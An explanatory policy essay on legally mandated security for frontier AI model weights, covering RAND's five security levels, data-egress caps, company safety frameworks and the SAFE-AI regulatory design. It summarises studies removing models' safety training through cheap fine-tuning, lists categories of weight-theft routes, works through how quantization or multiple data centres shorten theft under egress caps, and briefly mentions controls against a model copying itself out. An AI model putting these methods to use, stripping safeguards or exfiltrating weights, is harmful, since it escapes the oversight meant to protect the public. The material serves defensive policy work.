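# Mandatory security standards for privately controlled frontier AI, and whether they are enough

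## What it means to leave frontier AI in private hands but require stronger security

Mandatory security standards for frontier AI legally require the companies that train the most capable AI models to protect them, chiefly against theft, to a stated level. The companies still own the models, run them and sell access to them. This approach lies between letting companies choose their own precautions and having the state take over the work. People who favour security standards mostly worry about the wrong people getting hold of a model, while people who want public ownership tend to worry about the companies that already control it.

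### Frontier models and their weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, though definitions vary. RAND (2024), the US research organisation whose security scale most proposals draw on, counts models that match or exceed the best available when they are developed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models no more than a year behind the state of the art. Regulators often learn what a model can do only after training, so they have preferred to measure the computation used to train it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes 10^26 arithmetic operations as the emerging threshold and thinks governance can concentrate on five to ten very large companies.

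A frontier AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The weights are the numbers that set those strengths, and they are learned in training rather than written by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes on its training data, and that the model's abilities end up stored in them. The file containing a frontier model's weights can run to terabytes.

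Frontier models are expensive to train but cheap to run. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words. Someone who steals the weights, the numbers produced by training, avoids almost all of the expense. The thief needs only chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

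Weights are also easier to guard than a company's other secrets, because a company can keep them on a few locked-down servers and most staff never need to read the whole file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that the know-how behind a model sits in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and can leak in a conversation. This know-how is valuable, since better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A law that covers only weights would not require companies to protect it from rivals.

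Once a copy of a model is out, the developer cannot get it back. The developer can patch or withdraw a model on its own servers, or ban a user, but it cannot do any of this to a copy on somebody else's machine. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 2025 International AI Safety Report as saying that when anyone can download a model's weights, there is no way to roll back all existing copies. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta in March 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024.

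The copy's safeguards do not last long either. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a biological weapon. Anyone who holds the weights can undo this by fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on a small set of new examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several demonstrations. In one, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. In another, Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred examples. A passage by Jain and colleagues, which O'Brien and colleagues also quote, suggests this is so cheap because fine-tuning usually lays a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact underneath, so a little more training brings them back.

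Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive this treatment. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, attackers could undo them with fewer than 100 examples. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered dangerous material out of the training data, which looked more robust because the model has less to recover. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the absence of harmful data from a model does not guarantee that teaching it the harmful behaviour will take any minimum amount of effort. For now, it seems prudent to assume that anyone who steals a model can remove its safeguards.

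All of this applies before a model goes on sale, so a security duty that began only at public release would begin too late. Companies first use new models internally, a practice known as internal deployment. When OpenAI explained its part in a 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it named its recently launched GPT-5.6 Sol and, as the broadcaster DW reported, "an even more capable pre-release model." *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that developers now use AI to automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work. Its research priorities include ways to make outside authorities aware of internal deployments.

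### Theft, misuse and unchecked power

Security standards are designed to prevent outsiders from stealing a model's weights. For example, a foreign intelligence service could break into a developer's servers, copy the weights, fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, and run it in its own data centre.

Misuse is broader than theft. It covers any use of a model to cause serious harm, whether by a thief, a paying customer or an employee with a valid login. In April 2026 a handful of people in a private chat group reportedly got into Mythos, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had described as too dangerous to release. They did so on the day it was announced, reportedly by guessing where it was, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Unauthorised access is not in itself misuse, but someone who intended harm could have used the same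 route without copying the model's weights.

Customers can sometimes weaken a closed model's safety training without breaking into the company's systems. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own paid fine-tuning service, while the weights stayed with the company. Ten examples were enough, and the fine-tuning cost less than 20 cents.

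Even with stronger security, the people who lawfully control a very capable model may gain power that nobody else can check, perhaps without breaking any rule. For example, a few executives at a company whose internal model is well ahead of everything on the market could use it to outmanoeuvre competitors and the officials who are supposed to supervise them. Anthropic's handling of Mythos is a mild and possibly benign example of such discretion, since a private company judged for itself whether the world should have the model. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) draws the strong conclusion that a technology he likens to a weapon of mass destruction cannot stay "in the hands of oligarchs".

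These dangers overlap somewhat. An employee who copies weights to sell them is both an insider and a thief, and theft matters largely because of the misuse that may follow. But they need different remedies. Stronger security doesn't prevent misuse by a customer with a valid account, so the company also has to screen its customers and monitor what they do. Protecting against the company's own leadership requires someone outside the company with the authority to block its decisions.

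The technical literature already partly separates security from other risks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat information security, intentional misuse, unintended model behaviour and social effects such as addiction as separate categories. Their list has no category for the developer's own power. RAND chose a narrower scope, studying the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It excluded the misuse of legitimate access and the protection of a model's integrity, meaning assurance that nobody has secretly altered it.

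### Who owns, who runs and who can refuse

Proposals for governing frontier AI differ in who owns it, who directs the daily work, and who can stop a training run or a release. The usual arrangements are roughly as follows, though real schemes mix features from different rows.

| Arrangement | Owner of the weights | Day-to-day control | Power of veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Company | Company | Company alone |
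| Regulated private development | Company | Company, within binding rules | Company, plus a regulator as far as the law allows |
| Public-private partnership | Depends on the agreement | Joint project | Partners, including governments |
| Government project | State, or companies under its direction | State, or contractors it directs | State |

Some AI companies already regulate themselves. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out the precautions a company will take as its models become more capable, but they are voluntary, so a company can stop following its own framework whenever it wants.

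Moving from there to regulated private development transfers no property, but it gives the state some veto power over what companies do, and how much varies widely between proposals. In the strictest design in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a regulator could suspend the operations of a developer that failed to meet security standards. Those standards would leave a developer that met them free to train any model and decide whether to release it. Belfield describes a much more intrusive regime. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval in advance, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Regulators could also decide, after independent tests, whether a risky model may go on the market. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*,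 would have the state act as referee and companies as players. Both regimes fit that description, so it doesn't settle how much power the regulator should have.

A partnership also moves the daily work. Belfield proposes a joint project of the United States, its allies and companies, which could concentrate frontier training at heavily secured sites. He thinks it could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project led by large technology firms or a single state. Ackerman's nationalisation proposal would put ownership in public hands. Adam Thierer opposes government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying that every major technological revolution eventually provokes demands for central management.

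A government can also own part of an AI company without controlling it. In June, *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reported that President Trump was exploring government stakes in AI companies. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times story that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated giving US sovereign funds 5 percent of the leading companies. A 5 percent stake would entitle the government to a share of the profits but, without special rights, would not let it stop a release.

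Security standards leave the first two columns of the table unchanged and add a narrow veto to the last. They work directly against theft and should also reduce some misuse, since the measures that RAND calls urgent include cutting the number of people with access to weights and running programmes against insider threats. But they don't directly constrain paying customers or the executives who decide who gets access. A company that secured its weights perfectly would be the only party able to run its model, which might strengthen its position over everyone else. So how much do rules written against theft reduce misuse and unchecked power, and could they make unchecked power worse?

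### Why compel companies that already want to protect their property

Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that a developer has obvious reasons to guard its weights. The weights are valuable, a theft would embarrass the company, and the leading firms have money and skilled engineers. But the company bears only part of the harm from a theft. If a thief uses the model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer most of the damage. Economists call this an externality, and it leads companies to spend less on security than the public would want.

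Some invented figures show the size of the gap. Suppose a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, and a $300 million security programme would lower the chance of theft by ten percentage points. The programme saves the company $100 million in expected losses, so on its own accounts it is a bad buy. It saves society as a whole $1 billion. In general, a company that counts only its own losses will buy protection when

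cost < (reduction in probability) × (company's loss),

while the public interest favours buying it when

cost < (reduction in probability) × (company's loss + everyone else's loss).

US law has long applied this reasoning in other industries. Mitch and colleagues give the example of security rules for high-risk chemical plants. More than 89 million people lived or worked within two miles of those plants.

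Competition further weakens the incentive to invest in security. A developer that slows down to secure its systems may fall behind one that does not, so even a company willing to strengthen its security may hold back unless its rivals must do the same. A common standard removes that reason for holding back, at least among the companies it covers.

Mandatory standards would not cover every developer. Strict rules could slow American companies while competitors in China face nothing comparable, which is a serious concern. The expense could also fall hardest on small firms and protect the largest from competition. Mitch and colleagues accept both risks, and rate government-enforced standards as the most secure of their options and the most burdensome. They also concede that there is little precedent for a security lapse at an AI company causing great harm to society, so the case for strict rules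 depends heavily on how dangerous one expects the models to become. Expecting a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear accident can justify nuclear-style rules, but someone who doesn't expect one may reasonably settle for certification run by the industry.

The burden on companies depends on how strong an attacker the law requires them to defend against. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that basic protection of a company's know-how is close to ordinary good practice. Defending against the most capable states could require shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on where researchers may travel. RAND's five security levels rank protection by the strength of the attacker it should withstand.

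## The five security levels and how well companies meet them

RAND introduced its five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and five colleagues. They wanted to give companies and governments a common way to describe how much protection a set of security measures provides. They said their lists of measures were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so anyone who wants to write the scale into law has to turn expert advice into legal duties. The experts agreed less as the levels rose.

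### How RAND built the scale

The team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. With their help, the team sorted attackers into five classes by skill, money and existing access, then listed the ways an attacker might get hold of a model's weights. It included methods that it found evidence someone had used successfully in the real world, and could also include newer or more secret ones based on the experts' testimony alone.

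The list has 38 routes in nine categories. Four categories cover what most people would call hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords and other credentials, breaking the access control system, and going around it, for example by finding a forgotten and poorly protected copy. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation (training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities). The other four cover eavesdropping on equipment and isolated networks, physical intrusion (up to an armed break-in or a military takeover), compromised suppliers, and the recruitment of staff through bribery, extortion or planted job candidates. Strong defences in one category don't make up for weak ones in another, since even excellent network security won't stop an engineer who takes bribes.

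The experts then scored each route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A 1 meant at most a 20 percent chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company, and a 5 meant more than 80 percent. RAND generally placed a protective measure at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the relevant route. For example, the experts gave pressure applied through an investor a 1 for every class of attacker up to organised crime, but a 3, or 40 to 60 percent, for leading state hacking groups, so investor vetting first appears at SL4.

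These scores are rounded summaries of expert opinion. The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals but much less about states, whose best operations rarely become public. RAND also drew up its lists of measures by consulting experts, not by attacking systems built to each level. The lists are therefore considered guesses at how to reach the goal that defines each level.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | People and time | Budget for the operation |
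|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | One person with limited skills, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and company insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months (insiders have fewer resources but more access) | Up to $1 million |
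| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 specialists, one year, with state resources | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, with access built up over decades | Up to $1 billion |

An attacker at SL5 has a hundred times the money and ten times the people of one at SL4. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 addresses, but only a handful of the kind SL5 addresses. A developer at SL4 is therefore reasonably safe from a state that treats its model as one of many targets, but not from one that makes the model a top priority. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously than the other levels. It says that systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" the attacker, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most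 operations of the kind it addresses.

The scale also mostly assumes that any hostile state is foreign. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

### What changes from one level to the next

Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using a reputable cloud provider, requiring a second login step and installing updates.

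| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Security training and fake phishing emails | Background checks for all, and new screening every six months for people with access | Monitoring comparable to that of US nuclear weapons personnel for people with direct access | Bodyguards and counterintelligence support for key people |
| Access to weights | The relevant development team, using hardware security keys | Up to 100 people through a limited interface, 50 in an isolated room, 20 able to make copies | No one or two people can reach the machines without further approval | Nobody works on the system alone |
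| Hardware | Servers only, no laptops | Machines that run nothing less secure | Special-purpose chips at every connection | Key components with mathematically verified designs |
| Isolation | Internal network | A few centrally managed locations | Physically separate installations | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices |
| Data leaving | Logged | Capped on some interfaces | Capped in hardware on every connection | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network |
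| Independent layers of defence | None specified | Two | Four | Eight |

RAND leaves insiders out of the threats that SL2 is meant to stop, and calls them one of the biggest risks that remain at that level. SL3 addresses this risk mainly by preventing even authorised researchers from reading the model weights directly. Researchers can instead use functions that the security team has reviewed, run their own code on a machine that releases results very slowly, or work freely in a room that no electronic storage may enter or leave.

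Those functions need careful design, because a researcher could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns a single weight. Much existing software for debugging models and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works inside) gives full access to the weights, so it fails RAND's test. A company that took SL3 literally would have to rebuild some of the tools that its researchers, including its safety researchers, use every day. RAND also asks for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of staff, whichever is larger.

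At SL4 a company can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, because a state may know of flaws that nobody else has found. Restrictions have to be built into the equipment. An important measure is confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the chip that runs only approved code. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for large-scale use on AI chips. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet SL4, and popular machine learning software would probably fail the required review because it depends on so much outside code.

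Some of the SL4 measures are organisational. Changes to the code that guards the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who controls several employees' laptops cannot propose and approve a change overnight. The security team grows to about 100 people and gains a veto over product decisions that would weaken security. Staff also learn how to report suspected illegitimate access to someone outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior official is involved. Unlike most of the measures, this one applies to the company's leaders, but only if they do something illegitimate, such as smuggling the weights out.

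SL5 requires a model's weights to be isolated, but a commercial model has to answer customers over the internet. RAND proposes a device modeled on hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that store and use very sensitive encryption keys without revealing them. The AI version would hold the weights, answer queries and permit limited fine-tuning, but would have no way to output the weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device. In the meantime, a company could keep training and some research on a completely isolated network under armed guard, and ban connecting outside devices even during an outage.

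Companies do not have to start from a blank page, because many of these measures overlap with existing government rules:

- At SL2, RAND asks for the secure software practices of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.
- At SL3 it adds NIST's SP 800-171, which covers contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified federal information.
- SL4 calls for controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the federal programme for approving cloud services.
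- SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that of top secret, compartmented intelligence.

The link to NIST's AI-specific guidance is looser. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) adapts NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to large models. It places weight protection under Measure 2.7, in the part of the framework about evaluating whether a system is trustworthy. But its list of minimum steps for developers does not include weight protection by name. The list includes risk controls "as appropriate" and limits on the risk a company will tolerate.

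RAND observes that general frameworks like NIST's have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation decide what it needs. That is sensible for an organisation that bears its own losses, but less so for a frontier developer, whose security failures could also harm others. NIST's documents could supply much of the content of a mandatory standard, but somebody would still have to choose the level of security it requires.

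### How much a limit on outgoing data helps

Limits on outgoing data exploit the fact that weights are enormous and most of a model's answers are short. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (another word for its weights), each of which takes up two bytes. The full file is then

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes.

If the company allows no more than 10 gigabytes a day to leave the system, a thief who uses the entire allowance needs

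2,000 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes a day = 200 days.

That gives the company more than six months to notice, but the thief can shorten the theft by taking less data. According to RAND, models still perform decently when each weight is rounded to four bits, or half a byte. This would shrink the file to 500 gigabytes, which would take 50 days to steal. RAND also warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities, since many models consist of partly separate specialised components. Stealing a quarter of the compressed file would take 12.5 days. Because thieves may find other ways to reduce the file, RAND advises companies to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its real size, which in this example gives 20 days.

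A cap on network traffic is less effective when the model runs in several data centres. If the company runs it in ten and caps each at 10 gigabytes a day, a thief with access to all ten could copy a different tenth of the file from each and have the full, uncompressed file in 20 days. A cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive, which is why the higher levels involve so many guards and inspections. It doesn't prevent distillation either, because distillation works from the model's ordinary answers.

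Even 200 days only helps if somebody is watching. According to RAND, most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

RAND suggests much tighter caps than the one in this example. At SL4, it would limit the total across all connections to about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a 2-terabyte model, this is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 270 megabytes a day. At that rate, transferring a full copy would take 20 years, and a four-bit copy would take five.

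Some of RAND's other figures offer less protection than they seem to. For SL3, RAND suggests letting up to 50 researchers each extract 1 gigabyte a month. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take 600 gigabytes in a year, more than enough for the four-bit copy. RAND pairs this with an overall limit of around 1 percent of the weights per year, which provides the real protection. The SL5 allowance of 50 gigabytes a month would also let out a four-bit copy in ten months, so its value depends on the rule that several people review everything that leaves.

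RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether tight caps would impede legitimate use. Some thought that caps were extremely useful and barely noticeable, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous. A hypothetical example suggests that both sides are partly right. If 100 million people each receive 500 words a day from a chatbot, at six bytes a word, the service sends out 300 gigabytes of text daily. Under the SL4 cap it would need about 1,100 separate installations, and a thief who could draw on all of them would have the whole model within a week. A model used only by a few thousand researchers inside the company would easily fit under the same cap. Strict caps therefore look most promising for models used only inside a company, which may also be its most capable ones.

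### What companies promise and what they seem to have reached

Most leading developers have made some written commitment to security. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists the security of model weights as a common element. For example, a company might commit to keeping a model's weights safe from organised criminals once the model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon.

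A promise like that sounds like SL3, but it leaves many details unspecified, such as whether twenty people can copy the weights or two thousand. RAND noticed in 2024 that companies often defined their levels by the attackers they meant to keep out and had not yet set out concrete plans for doing so. Mitch and colleagues also describe companies' voluntary approaches to security as inconsistent.

The most detailed assessment of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. It scores twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, with the reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent, and the median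 was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could do much better by adopting practices their rivals already use.

The evaluators place security under "containment", meaning controls that stop people from stealing a model and stop the model from copying itself out. Containment is one part of "risk treatment", along with safeguards against misuse, evidence that a model is safe, and continued monitoring. The median score for risk treatment was 21 percent, and the best practices combined would have scored 54 percent. Because the score covers all these parts, a company with a strong promise on security could still score poorly.

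The evaluators scored what companies had written down. They acknowledge that a document may not reflect what a company does, and that they checked whether commitments were present, not whether they were good. A very secure company would score badly if it published little, while a company with a detailed policy would score well even if it ignored that policy. The scores are therefore a better measure of whether outsiders could hold a company to its commitments than of whether a spy could get in. The results on accountability are poor. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and it is often unclear who has the final say.

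Companies can also rewrite their promises. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions made commitments weaker or vaguer without a clear justification, and they note that outsiders struggle to tell a sensible update from a retreat unless the company explains its changes. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, but METR's comparison uses the earlier version 2.2, and the SaferAI scores date from December 2025. Anthropic's first place was therefore for a policy that is no longer in force, and its old security commitments may have changed.

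There is less evidence about how secure companies actually are. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay from 2026, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which should stop criminal groups and insiders but not states. Other sources fit that estimate fairly well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who built a parallel five-level scale for research know-how, think most frontier developers might already be taking the measures at its lower levels. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, say RAND's framework has not been fully implemented.

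SL3 still seems a generous estimate on a strict reading of RAND's list. At a company that met it, no researcher could read the weights directly, at most 20 people could copy them, and staff with access would go through extensive screening twice a year. Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. The leading companies seem more likely to have many of the SL3 measures but lack some of the inconvenient ones. Since an attacker needs only one way in, a company with nine-tenths of the measures may have much less than nine-tenths of the protection.

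The attackers are also improving. RAND defined its classes of attackers by headcount and budget in 2024, and it cautioned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to strengthen attackers who have few resources. If an attacker with $10,000 and a good model can soon do what used to take a criminal syndicate, a company could keep every measure on the SL3 list and no longer be secure against the attackers SL3 is meant to stop. A law that copied RAND's lists would therefore need frequent updating. The law could avoid this by naming the attackers a company must withstand, but inspectors would then find it harder to tell whether the company was complying.

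### Is SL5 out of reach?

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

A fast-moving company has further reasons to object. Its researchers constantly experiment on the weights, and under SL5 many routine tasks would require supervised visits to a guarded room. The company would also have to inspect its machines every week and drop suppliers it could not vet. If it accepted these measures alone, it might lose its lead to a rival with weaker security, and the most dangerous model would then be less well protected. The benefit is also uncertain. RAND's experts disagreed most about the most expensive measures.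 At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures were already enough to stop every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority state operation.

The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the most practical reply. The Task Force is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, and includes about 50 people from AI companies, data centres, chip suppliers and national security. It agrees that current best practice falls short of SL5. It aims to do enough groundwork that a US developer could switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, but it is not asking companies to adopt SL5 today. It is drafting a technical standard and a roadmap, building prototypes of new security measures, and preparing proposals for joint research with government agencies.

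This answers much of the objection, because the slowest steps, such as redesigning data centres and developing new hardware, can start well before anyone has to work under SL5 rules. RAND generally advises companies to get one level right before investing in the next, but it makes an exception for measures with long lead times. It also says it left out solutions that would require novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, so the remaining work is mostly engineering. RAND suggests that protection could depend on the risk a model poses, so a developer could keep one exceptionally dangerous model at SL5 and sell access to weaker ones under lighter rules.

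The reply is less convincing about cost. Better interfaces should reduce the loss of productivity, as RAND argues, but nobody yet knows by how much. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, sensibly proposes that government and industry run a small pilot that serves a model under advanced security measures, to see whether this works and what it costs. Nevo wants to go further, with a national sprint towards SL5. Some government involvement seems hard to avoid, because companies know less than intelligence agencies about how the strongest attackers operate.

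Timing may be the bigger problem. The Task Force thinks that, on the default path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. The models most worth stealing would then arrive while their developers were still protected mainly against criminals. Even if the groundwork were finished, a company that waited for such a model before switching to SL5 would leave it exposed for three to six months.

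## How a mandatory security regime would work

RAND's security levels describe how well a company protects its weights. They don't specify who must reach which level, how anyone would check, or what should happen to a company that falls short. Mitch and colleagues, also at RAND, addressed these questions in 2025 by studying how the United States already makes private companies guard dangerous or sensitive things. They then designed four approaches for AI. Some bills now before Congress resemble the strictest approach, called SAFE-AI.

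### Lessons from power plants, chemical stores and hospitals

Mitch and colleagues say they compared seven American regimes, but they list eight. Three protect physical sites: nuclear power plants, facilities that hold dangerous chemicals, and the electricity grid. The others protect health records, payment card data, contractors' classified files, other sensitive defence information, and the cloud services that federal agencies use. The team also reviewed the literature and held 17 interviews in early 2025, though relatively few were with people then working at AI companies. A bigger limitation is that there is little public data on how secure the companies under these regimes are. The evidence mostly covers whether companies follow the rules, so the team could not say which regime protects best.

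The team concluded that a regime needs four elements: a governing body with enough authority, staff and expertise; clear security requirements; a way to verify that companies meet them; and penalties or rewards that make compliance worthwhile. When one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more gaps remained.

For years the electricity industry's own association, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, ran a voluntary scheme that some companies did not fully follow. The association asked for legal backing, and Congress gave it enforcement powers in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout.

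Health care regulators had the authority but lacked the staff. The health privacy law HIPAA covers more than a million organisations. The number of federal investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, and at one point there were only 60, or about one for every 17,000 organisations. Breaches and complaints rose over the same period. A frontier AI regulator would oversee only a handful of companies, although each would need far more expert attention than a doctor's surgery.

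Several regimes relied too heavily on companies' assessments of themselves. The Department of Defense at first let contractors certify their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. In 2019, auditors checked a sample of contractors and found some without multifactor authentication, the second login step that belongs at SL1. Outside checks can also fail. Researchers tested the scanning tools used for payment card certification and found that some missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses sometimes got certificates.

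Regulators seldom imposed their harshest penalties and mostly used the threat of them to get problems fixed. The threat is strongest when a company cannot operate without permission, as with a nuclear operator and its licence. It is weaker for a contractor doing classified work, which can stop taking that work if it finds the rules too burdensome.

### SAFE-AI, step by step

Under SAFE-AI, Congress would turn the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation into an AI Safety and Security Institute that could set and enforce security rules. A five-member board, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee major decisions. Suppose an invented company, Fenwick, has annual revenue of $2 billion and plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations.

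Fenwick would register the model through a secure portal, giving the estimated computation, the type of model and the source of the computing power. The computation determines the model's risk tier. In Mitch and colleagues' illustrative figures, the top tier covers models above 10^26 operations, including Fenwick's, and the middle tier runs from 10^23 to 10^26. Anything smaller falls into the bottom tier, where developers certify their own compliance.

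Fenwick would then assess the weaknesses of its systems, buildings, staff practices and suppliers, and write a security plan. The plan would have to satisfy two kinds of rules. Prescriptive rules list specific controls, which could roughly match SL3. Outcome-based rules set a goal, such as preventing a skilled state from copying or altering the weights, and let Fenwick choose how to meet it. Mitch and colleagues illustrate the difference with a university building that stores dangerous chemicals. A rule requiring a fence around every site makes little sense on an open campus, but a rule requiring the university to keep intruders away from the chemicals would let it control access to that one building.

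The outcome-based rules are meant to achieve SL3 to SL4. Even if Fenwick complied fully, a state that made stealing Fenwick's model a top priority might still succeed.

The institute's staff would review the plan, visit Fenwick's sites, and interview its executives, developers and security staff, then compare the plan with what they found. Mitch and colleagues do not say whether Fenwick would have to wait for approval before it began training. A bill would need to settle this, because a partly trained model may already be worth stealing.

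Government hackers from the National Security Agency or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would also try to break in, and could draw on classified knowledge of how foreign states operate. They could also spend longer than commercial testers, whose tests typically last two or three months. CISA's team once spent eight months testing a single federal agency. A successful break-in would prove that Fenwick had a weakness, but a failed attempt would be weaker evidence that it was secure, because SL4 should withstand an attacker with 100 specialists and a year. CISA also lost some of its testers to government cuts in early 2025.

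From then on, Fenwick would report serious incidents within 72 hours and lesser ones every quarter. Its employees could report violations to the institute in confidence.

If inspectors found a critical failure, Fenwick would typically get 30 days to fix it before any fine. For the worst violations, Mitch and colleagues suggest a fine of $10 million plus, for example, $5 million a day, with a cap on the total of perhaps 2 percent of annual revenue. Fenwick's cap would be

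0.02 × $2 billion = $40 million,

which it would reach after (40 − 10) ÷ 5 = 6 days. After that, further delay would cost it nothing more in fines. Recall the invented $300 million security programme that would save its owner $100 million in expected losses. Even if a company that refused to buy it were certain to pay a $40 million fine, the programme would save the company only $140 million, so paying the fine would still be cheaper.

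Suspension is a much stronger penalty. The institute could stop Fenwick from training or deploying frontier models until it fixed the problem. If that halted all its sales, Fenwick would lose about $5.5 million a day, with no cap, and fall behind its rivals. But a suspension would also hurt Fenwick's customers, so the institute might hesitate to use it. A law based on SAFE-AI would probably deter large companies better with a higher cap on fines.

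### Three weaker options

Mitch and colleagues rate SAFE-AI against three alternatives. The ratings are their own judgements, and no one has tried any of the four on frontier developers in this form.

| Approach | Why a company would comply | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | The law requires it | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | It wants government customers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
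| Industry certification | It wants a good reputation | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | It finds the help useful | Low | Low | Low |

Authorisation for federal use would extend FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services, to AI developers. Agencies already use several frontier models through approved clouds, but the developers do not have to apply the full set of controls where they build the models. An accredited assessor would check each developer, which would need a higher security level for more sensitive data. Models that handle secret or top secret material would need SL5. That is stricter than SAFE-AI, and RAND thought it impossible in 2024, so agencies might have to choose between waiving the rule and doing without the best models. A developer could also avoid the rules by turning down federal work.

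Under industry certification, developers would form a consortium, write the standards themselves and agree to follow them. Outside auditors would check their compliance, and the consortium could publicly withdraw a certificate. The rules might be more practical, since the companies' engineers know their systems better than officials do. But strict rules would discourage companies from joining, and the most careless company would have the least reason to join.

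Under voluntary collaboration, the government would help with break-in tests, background checks, intelligence and technical standards. Some of this help would be useful under any approach. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures RAND lists for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance. They found no detailed standard for several important measures, including SL4's four independent layers of defence, and inspectors will struggle to enforce those measures without one.

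### Hassabis's standards body

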